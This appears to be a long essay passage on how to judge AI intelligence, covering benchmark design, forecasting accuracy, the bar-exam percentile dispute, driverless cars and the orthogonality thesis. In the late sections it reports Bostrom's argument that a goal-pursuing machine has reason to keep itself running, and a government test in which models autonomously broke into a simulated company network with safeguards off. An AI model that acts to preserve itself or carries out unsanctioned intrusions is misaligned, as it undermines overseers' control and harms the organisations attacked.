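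Their argument doesn't rule out every ranking. If a new model beats its predecessor on every task, it is more capable, at least on those tasks, however they are weighted. A single number also loses less information when abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an IQ score helps predict a person's other abilities. The same correlations may not hold for a program, so one high score doesn't prove broad ability.

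An odd mistake doesn't prove that a machine is unintelligent. A program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far less intelligent than we are only if all tasks lay on one scale of difficulty, so that anyone who could do a hard task could do every easier one. Without such a scale, the mistake shows only a blind spot. People have blind spots too. We fall for optical illusions, and this might look ridiculous to a creature that never saw them.

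Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that an odd error proves little on its own. A defender of AI could abuse this argument by dismissing every failure as strangeness, which would be as bad as dismissing every success as mimicry. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, a system that failed in enough ordinary situations would have less general intelligence, so it matters how many such failures it has.

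### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google published a test for such blind spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that are easy for people but that AI models still sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

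The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

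The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best five did much better than this, so their errors must cluster in a small share of the families.

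Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before answering helped much less with vision than with text, so a lack of time to think was probably not the main cause.

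A few months earlier, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) had found a more severe weakness in older models, using visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 of 85 questions right and none in 11 of the 17 kinds of task. A model that gets nothing right may lack the ability. The best five models in Humanity's First Exam solved every family of tasks at least once when they had several attempts, so they seem to have the abilities but use them unreliably.

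### Is it fair to pick questions that models fail?

Kelly and colleagues tested their original questions on five models in May and June 2026, with four attempts each, and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. Each question also had to be easy to explain and solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. An exam made up of optical illusions and long multiplication could embarrass people in the same way.

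Whether such a selection is unfair depends on what people infer from the results. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly and a tester builds an exam from the other ten. The model may score close to zero on the exam, but that score would be a misleading estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

Picking such questions makes sense, though, for finding out where a model fails. A random sample of everyday questions would have to be enormous to contain many rare failures, and those failures can matter a great deal. Rojas points out that small error rates add up over tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will probably make at least one mistake in a task of 23 steps. Car makers similarly crash cars on purpose to find their weaknesses, but these tests don't measure how often the cars will crash on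 the road.

Comparing the models with people is harder. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and on average they were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. The best five models beat that average, also on a single attempt, even though the selection of questions favoured people. The models' scores and the raters' average aren't strictly comparable, since the latter seems to cover only the original questions.

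If the raters made their errors at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's errors cluster too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who got an everyday question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again. Researchers would have to measure people's consistency to compare it with the models', preferably using new variations of a question, because people may remember one they have already answered.

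Choosing questions that models fail can also leave a test with many wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a stricter filter than Humanity's First Exam. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Scale Labs reports that contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and that 13,000 passed the filter and went to human reviewers.

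Suppose 3% of the submitted questions, or 2,100, had a wrong answer in the key. A model that answered one of these correctly would be marked wrong, so nearly all of them would pass the filter. They would then make up about 16% of the 13,000, and the reviewers would have to catch them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly could score only about 84%. Humanity's First Exam is better protected against this error because several people answered each original question independently.

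### Can we define intelligence without reference to humans?

Both exams still use people as the standard, since one consists of questions that people find easy and the other of questions that only experts can answer. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence in 2007 that doesn't mention humans at all. They define the intelligence of an agent *π*, meaning any system that acts, as

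Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program, for example, counts four times as much as one with a 12-bit program.

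Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. The length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two games has the shorter program and therefore counts for more. The definition may leave people out, but someone still has to choose the language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent's score depends so heavily on this choice that the measure is subjective.

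In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) argues that existing definitions are too centred on humans to allow a fair comparison with AI. Chen borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a scientific definition of an everyday word can't be true or false, only more or less satisfactory. A good one is exact, simple and useful to science, and stays reasonably close to the ordinary meaning. Zoologists, for instance, improved on the everyday word "fish" when they stopped applying it to whales. After comparing six definitions of intelligence by these criteria, Chen proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

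The second ability matters because a system that foresaw every fire but never raised the alarm would hardly seem intelligent. But somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. An animal benefits from food and safety, while an LLM has no comparable needs, so its developers or users would have to choose for it. Somebody also has to decide which predictions matter, since LLMs learn by predicting text and bats are good at predicting where a moth will be. Carnap's requirement to stay close to the ordinary meaning also brings back a human standard, because people formed their idea of intelligence mostly by comparing one another.

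Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any attempt to list and weight all possible tasks without bias will either fail or produce many equally plausible scales. They seem right, but this is a problem only for people who want one score for intelligence in general. A hospital that needs someone to read X-rays can reasonably test for that and ignore echolocation. The hospital would be making a mistake only if it treated the result as a measure of intelligence in general.

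### Testing a machine step by step

Take an accountancy firm that wants to know whether an LLM can find mistakes in tax returns. It could proceed like this:

1. **Decide what would count as success before testing.** The firm might require the model to find 95 of 100 known mistakes and raise no more than five false alarms.
2. **Choose returns that match the purpose.** A random sample of ordinary returns will show how often the model fails in normal work. A separate set of awkward cases will show where it fails, and the firm should report the two scores separately.
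3. **Check the answer key.** Several accountants should examine each return independently. If the model disagrees with the key, someone should find out which is right.
4. **Treat people and the model alike.** Both should get the same instructions and examples, and whatever tools they would have at work. The firm should record how much reasoning it let the model do.
5. **Use new material, and repeat it.** The returns should not have been available when the model was trained. The firm should change names, amounts and layouts, run each version several times, and report how often the model is right every time as well as on a single try.
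6. **After a failure, remove one side demand at a time.** If the model misses mistakes in scanned forms but finds them when someone types in the figures, it can check returns but has trouble reading scans. It still isn't ready for a firm that works from scans.
7. **After a success, look for shortcuts.** If all the faulty returns happened to contain round numbers, the firm should try faulty returns without round numbers and correct returns with them.
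8. **Claim only what the test supports.** A model that passes can check this kind of return under these conditions. Whether it can advise a client on selling a house needs another test.

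## Do people overrate machines as often as they underrate them?

Few people test a machine carefully before they form an opinion of it. Most rely on a conversation or a headline, and some computer scientists have warned since the 1960s that either can lead people to think far too highly of a program. If people overrate machines more often than they underrate them, pride in human intelligence can't be the main flaw in how they judge machines.

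### ELIZA's users

Weizenbaum gave the most famous of these warnings after he published his program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' own words back to them. If someone typed "My boyfriend made me come here", the program swapped the pronouns and replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". It had no information about boyfriends, yet some users credited it with understanding, even when they knew how simple it was. Weizenbaum wrote in a 1976 book that a very short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit programs with understanding they lack is now called the ELIZA effect. Hofstadter's example is a person who sees "THANK YOU" on the screen of a cash machine and supposes that the machine is grateful.

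Weizenbaum spent much of his later career criticising his own field. He detested the idea of computerised psychotherapy and believed that only humans should attempt certain acts of thought. McCarthy accused him of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude. But Weizenbaum objected largely to what people might hand over to computers, and he could have kept that objection no matter how good the programs became.

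ELIZA is weaker evidence of overrating than its fame suggests, because the story rests on anecdotes about users. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would make the program talk nonsense, so they must have had some idea of its weaknesses. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam disliked her father's story about a secretary whom ELIZA had supposedly fooled. She thought he had missed the woman's need for somewhere to put her feelings. People can confide in a program, as they do in a diary, without believing that it is listening.

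### Companions, tools and machines

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, measured what people believe. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to one of four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of less than five minutes, and the fourth watched nothing. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in one part, which explained how an LLM generates text (the "machine" video), described the tasks it suits (the "tool" video), or presented it as a possible social partner with intentions of its own (the "companion" video).

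Everyone then rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The capacities fell into three clusters:

| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a cluster that included intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect persisted when the researchers left those out, so viewers inferred more than the narrator told them. The effect appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants. Half a point is a modest change, but the video changed opinions about LLMs' minds without giving any evidence of better performance. The low scores in the second row matter as much, because even after the companion video, the average participant was close to denying that LLMs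 have an emotional life.

Viewers of the companion video rated their trust in what LLMs produce at 4.31, against 4.77 for viewers of the tool video. A higher opinion of a machine's mind can therefore go with a lower opinion of its answers, although these group averages don't show that any individual overrated the first and underrated the second. One person could easily do both, apologising to a chatbot for hurting its feelings but not trusting it with a translation it would get right. Thinking of a chatbot as a companion may even encourage this distrust, since companions have moods and opinions, while people expect a tool to work the same way every time.

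In the follow-up, Allison Chen and colleagues also measured how often people followed an LLM's answers. Participants answered eight obscure questions, such as whether anyone can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question had two possible answers, and participants saw a response from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75% of the time and were no better than chance at telling when to disagree. They followed 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones.

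People would have agreed with the answers half the time by guessing, so they gave some weight even to answers that made no sense, which looks like overrating. In their defence, they had no way to check the facts, and a real chatbot would have been right more often than Theta. The videos made little difference here, except that people who had seen the machine video followed only 57% of the contradictory answers.

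### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A comparison with the wrong humans can also lead people to overrate a machine. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which aspiring lawyers take in much of the United States, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Journalists and legal scholars widely repeated the figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile. GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400, but the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report cited no source for its figure. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had said in a footnote that the score approached the 90th percentile on a chart available online. Martínez found that the figure fitted a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who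 take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against more suitable groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
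| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is lower because removing everyone who failed removes only people whom GPT-4 had beaten. If a share *f* of candidates fail, a passing score that beats a share *P* of all candidates beats

(*P* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

of those who pass. With *P* = 62% and, say, *f* = 30%, this comes to about 46%. So the same exam paper can put GPT-4 in the top tenth of candidates or slightly below the average new lawyer.

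The estimates for first-time candidates assume that scores follow a normal curve, and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so* reports that the original researchers reject the conclusion. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how they had graded the essays. GPT-4 still passed, whereas its predecessor had scored below about nine in ten candidates. The headline exaggerated its rank, and readers who took the rank as a measure of legal skill made a further mistake, since a machine's exam results may not indicate the same abilities as a person's. The model is long obsolete, but the meaning of a claim that a newer one "beats 90% of experts" still depends on which experts it was compared with.

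### Who gains from each error

OpenAI had a product to sell. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that people make some of the grandest claims about AI "with at least one eye on marketing". People who warn about AI's dangers may also gain from high estimates, because a warning about a feeble machine attracts little attention or money. Weizenbaum is an exception, since he was alarmed that people took a feeble machine for a capable one.

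Underrating machines benefits those who sell the human alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company whose business is human superforecasting, had already disputed similar claims in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which argued for combining superforecasters with AI. The company's *Not So Fast* called the announcement of parity "clickbait".

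Its main objection was that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the models kept improving. This complaint is reasonable whoever makes it, and answering it requires newer comparisons. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup.

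AI companies can also have reasons to look less capable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, because high scores would invite scrutiny. Respondents seem to have overestimated this reluctance, and their forecasts for the test were far too low.

### What forecasters expected

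Forecasts have an advantage over most opinions about machines, because somebody can eventually check them. In 2022 a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these concerned AI's results on tests:

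| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so no single row proves a mistake. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they weren't independent, since a better language model tends to raise several scores at once, so the four rows may all reflect the same large misjudgement.

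People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. The survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. They would seem likely to overrate AI, but their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mixed:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
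|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasts made in 2025 for 2026 were mostly too low again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups in October and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low. Company leaders' forecasts were usually somewhat too high, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario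 written as a warning, also slightly overestimated the pace of progress, which has been 70% to 90% as fast as it described, but it underestimated the leading company's revenue.

Bold individual predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of the five predictions it has settled as misses, including that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site seeks out the most prominent predictions, so its count is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

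People corrected themselves in the follow-up panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts, while the public's estimates had hardly changed.

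Older forecasts about AI did not all err in the same direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and judged their predictions "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that entrants in an earlier forecasting tournament had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications.

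### Why low forecasts don't show attachment

A person who wants humans to stay on top might well predict that machines will improve slowly, but so might someone with no feelings about it who reasons from past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland about one such prediction, the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

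Mayland noted that the seven problems were about 100 years old on average and that mathematicians had solved one, or roughly one solution in 700 problem-years. The six remaining problems over the five years to 2030 make 30 problem-years, so this record alone suggests about a 4% chance (30/700) that anyone would solve one. A forecaster who used only this record would give AI a very low probability of solving one, without needing any opinion about human uniqueness.

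Mayland also considered a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide how far to believe a chief executive talking about his own product, and settled on a forecast of 40% by 2030. The median for both experts and superforecasters was about 20%. He thought some of those forecasters might not have seen the remark.

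Hassabis's forecast turned out to be close. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says the proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that specialise in such proofs endorsed it the next day. Discounting a seller's claims is usually sensible, but here it made people's forecasts worse.

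Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027, and that forecast will probably look good. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A low number can therefore reflect the prize's rules rather than a low opinion of machines. Those rules don't explain the forecasts of the AI researchers whom Todd cites. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them were asked when AI would solve an open problem of this calibre, and their median answer was about 2054. But AI researchers gain when people think highly of AI, so a wish to defend humanity is an unlikely explanation for their answer.

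Todd's forecasts were also too low, despite a published argument that AI might match humans by 2030. Todd blames uncertainty about whether a recent acceleration would last, and the mistake of treating exponential growth as linear. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, it reaches 32% two years after the start. Someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 10%.

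The 2022 tournament is a little harder to explain away. Its participants were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they actually did. So the participants can't simply have expected all technology to disappoint. A reluctance to believe in thinking machines would fit this pattern, but so would a lack of information. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters' later revisions favour this second explanation, because people protecting a belief would probably not have raised their estimates so readily when the evidence changed.

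### Which error is larger?

The answer depends on what people are judging. Recent forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of progress on tests and in mathematics, with the largest errors among superforecasters and the public. Company leaders overestimated it. On the economy, forecasters underestimated revenue, but Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or national income by now.

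However, a wrong forecast about future machines doesn't show that someone misjudges current ones, because they can know exactly what a current model does and still misjudge how fast its successors will improve. On present abilities, the meta-analyses of whether people prefer humans or AI found preferences in both directions, but a patient's preference for a human doctor doesn't show how many diagnoses they think an AI would get right.

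There is no agreed answer about machines' minds and feelings to compare people's opinions with. Allison Chen and colleagues had participants rate LLMs on five cognitive and five emotional capacities in November 2024 and August 2025. The average cognitive rating fell from 5.58 to 5.22, although the models had improved, while the average emotional rating barely changed. Participants may have overrated LLMs at first and corrected their view by using them, or they may have started to underrate them. The ratings can't show which happened, because a score of 5 out of 7 for "reasoning about things" doesn't correspond to any measured level of performance.

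None of these studies had the same people say what a chatbot feels, how much they care about human superiority, and how often the chatbot would get a particular job right, and then checked that last estimate against a test.

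## Must a machine think like a person to matter?

Test results can show that a forecast about AI was too low, but they can't settle whether a machine is really intelligent. Some writers think we can leave that question open when we ask how much is at stake, because a machine can change people's lives without having a mind like theirs. Their argument has four steps:

1. A machine's effects depend on what it does.
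2. What it does depends on its capability, on what people give it access to, and on how widely and cheaply they can run it.
3. None of these requires a human-like mind.
4. So doubts about whether a machine is "really" intelligent don't settle how large its effects will be.

Scale matters when judging a machine's mistakes. Suppose a bank clerk decides 2,000 loan applications a year and gets 5% of them wrong, making 100 mistakes. A program that gets only 1% wrong but decides ten million applications makes 100,000. Clerks would have made 500,000 mistakes on the same applications, but different clerks make different mistakes, whereas the program may turn down the same kind of applicant every time. We can work this out without knowing whether the program understands what a loan is.

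The conclusion is modest because someone could accept it and still expect AI to have very small effects, as long as they had a reason other than its lack of a real mind.

The claim that capability doesn't require a human-like mind is the most open to dispute. Descartes thought that a machine without reason could never handle every situation in life. If he was right, a lack of understanding would limit what machines can do, and people can test this by checking whether machines fail at the tasks where his view predicts failure. Searle's doubt can't be tested this way, because the answers from his Chinese Room are perfectly good.

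### Where the argument comes from

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in *The threats to computing science* (1984) that whether machines can think is about as relevant as "whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine crosses the sea whether or not we call its movement swimming.

Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. People often quote this remark in support of taking AI seriously, but he was complaining that Turing's question had confused computer scientists about their subject. In the same talk he mocked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever we can do, only better and cheaper. He described trying in June to order a telephone for September and being told by the company that after 30 days he "would be dropped out of the computer". His comparison is a reason to stop arguing about the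 word "think", but not a reason to expect much from machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this repeated improvement and called it an "intelligence explosion".

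Whether the explosion happens depends on how quickly each improvement follows the last, which Good's definition doesn't specify. If the first new design takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, however many designs there are. If improvements get harder to find, so that each takes as long as the last, progress continues at a steady pace and there is no explosion.

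Good's definition covers what the machine can do and leaves open how it does it. He thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and that people would probably build the machine in their own image, but this was a guess about how people would develop the first machine. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since other machines would design them.

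In a 2006 draft of a book chapter published in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans fill one tiny circle, because we all inherited nearly the same brain. AIs could be almost anywhere else, and two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky also thinks the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein instead of humans in general. He says people who claim that intelligence is no match for a gun forget that human intelligence produced guns. In his view, the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is "a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human.

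Drawing human intelligence as a dot on a line assumes a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject in describing AI as "strange intelligence". A map of possible minds doesn't need such a scale, but we can't infer which minds engineers will build from how many are possible. Large language models learn from human writing, so they may resemble us much more than a mind picked at random from the map would.

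Stuart Armstrong similarly argues in *Smarter Than Us* (2014) that humans steer the future because they are the smartest species, although others are stronger and faster, so machines smarter than humans could end up steering it instead. This is a good reason to care about intelligence in the sense of the ability to get things done, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build such machines.

### Capability without human goals

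In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A very intelligent machine therefore might not come to want sensible things. It could, for example, use its skill only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

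Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at arranging his life so that all the agony fell on Tuesdays. Bostrom concludes that a system can be irrational by our standards and still have great influence on the world.

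The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations are possible. It doesn't say how likely engineers are to produce a brilliant machine with a bizarre goal.

The four-step argument lists only capability, access and scale, and leaves out goals. Yudkowsky calls a similar omission the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because the machine may not have that goal. What a machine does also depends on its goals or its user's. Adding goals to the argument doesn't mean a machine must have a human-like mind to matter, since Bostrom's sand-counter has a goal no human has. But it does mean that we can't infer benefits or disasters from capability alone.

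### Defining AI by its effects

If AI matters because of its effects, we could define the important kind by those effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as, roughly, AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He noted that such a system might lack many human abilities. By contrast, Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel).

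Karnofsky's definition avoids the problem of weighing one ability against another, but we can't tell whether a new system is transformative by examining it, because that depends on what people do with it over many years. The same program might qualify in a country that adopted it widely but not in one that banned it. Also, "transformative AI will change the world" is true by definition, so it can't be a reason to expect such AI.

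Capability thresholds avoid these drawbacks, since testers can check them before a product goes on sale. OpenAI, for instance, rates its models by how much they could do in a cyberattack, and the highest rating is "Critical". To assign a rating, it has to find out what a model can do without having to decide whether the model is intelligent.

One can expect large effects from AI while denying that it is intelligent at all. Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, and he expects its effects to be large.

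### A simulated company network

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network without human help. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

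| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

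Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The conditions also favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

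All these reservations concern what the model did and under what conditions, not whether it understood what it was doing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also issued a warning without waiting for that question to be answered. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

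### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company has an obvious interest in this figure, and it depends on which drivers count as comparable, just as GPT-4's rank on the bar exam depended on the other candidates. But only a very large error in the comparison would remove the whole difference.

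On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

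California's officials could act without knowing whether a car understands what a police officer is, and so could the passengers who chose to get in. But the freeway incidents also point to a weakness in the argument, because a machine can have a better average record than people and still drive round a line of police cars. A person who has driven safely in a city for years will almost certainly know not to do this, so driving examiners don't need to test for it.

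### What a human-like mind would tell us

We can infer less from a machine's success at one task than from a person's, which makes it harder to judge where the machine will fail, what else it can do, and whether it can replace a worker.

Some programs that label pictures make mistakes when someone changes an image too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which showed that such programs were responding consistently to features of the data that people can't see. The mistakes were reasonable given the programs' method, but nobody could have predicted them by looking at the pictures.

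People often imagine themselves in a machine's place. In a 1996 experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, Barrett and Keil told people stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to treat Uncomp as if it could be in only one place and do one thing at a time, like a person.

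Yudkowsky suggests predicting a machine's behaviour from its goals instead. When a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict the turns. Bostrom adds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. For example, a machine that is trying to achieve something next year has a reason to keep running until then, whether or not it values its own survival. These methods work only if we know roughly what the machine's goal is and the machine is good at achieving it. Passengers in a driverless car rely on the same kind of prediction, which failed at the construction site.

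A machine's effects are harder to forecast when it thinks in an unfamiliar way, but the unfamiliarity doesn't make them smaller. If anything, it is a reason for more caution, because the people in charge won't know where to look for problems.

A person who can break into a well-defended network could probably also repair one, explain the work to a manager and learn a related job. We can't assume that a model that breaks into one has these other abilities. This limits how far we can extrapolate from Zero Energy, but it doesn't make the ability the model showed less important, because an attacker needs only that one.

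**Whether it can replace a worker.** Most jobs combine many tasks, and a machine that can't do all of them can't simply take someone's place. Suppose a machine does a share *s* of the hours in a job almost instantly and a person does the rest. Each person can then do

1 / (1 − *s*)

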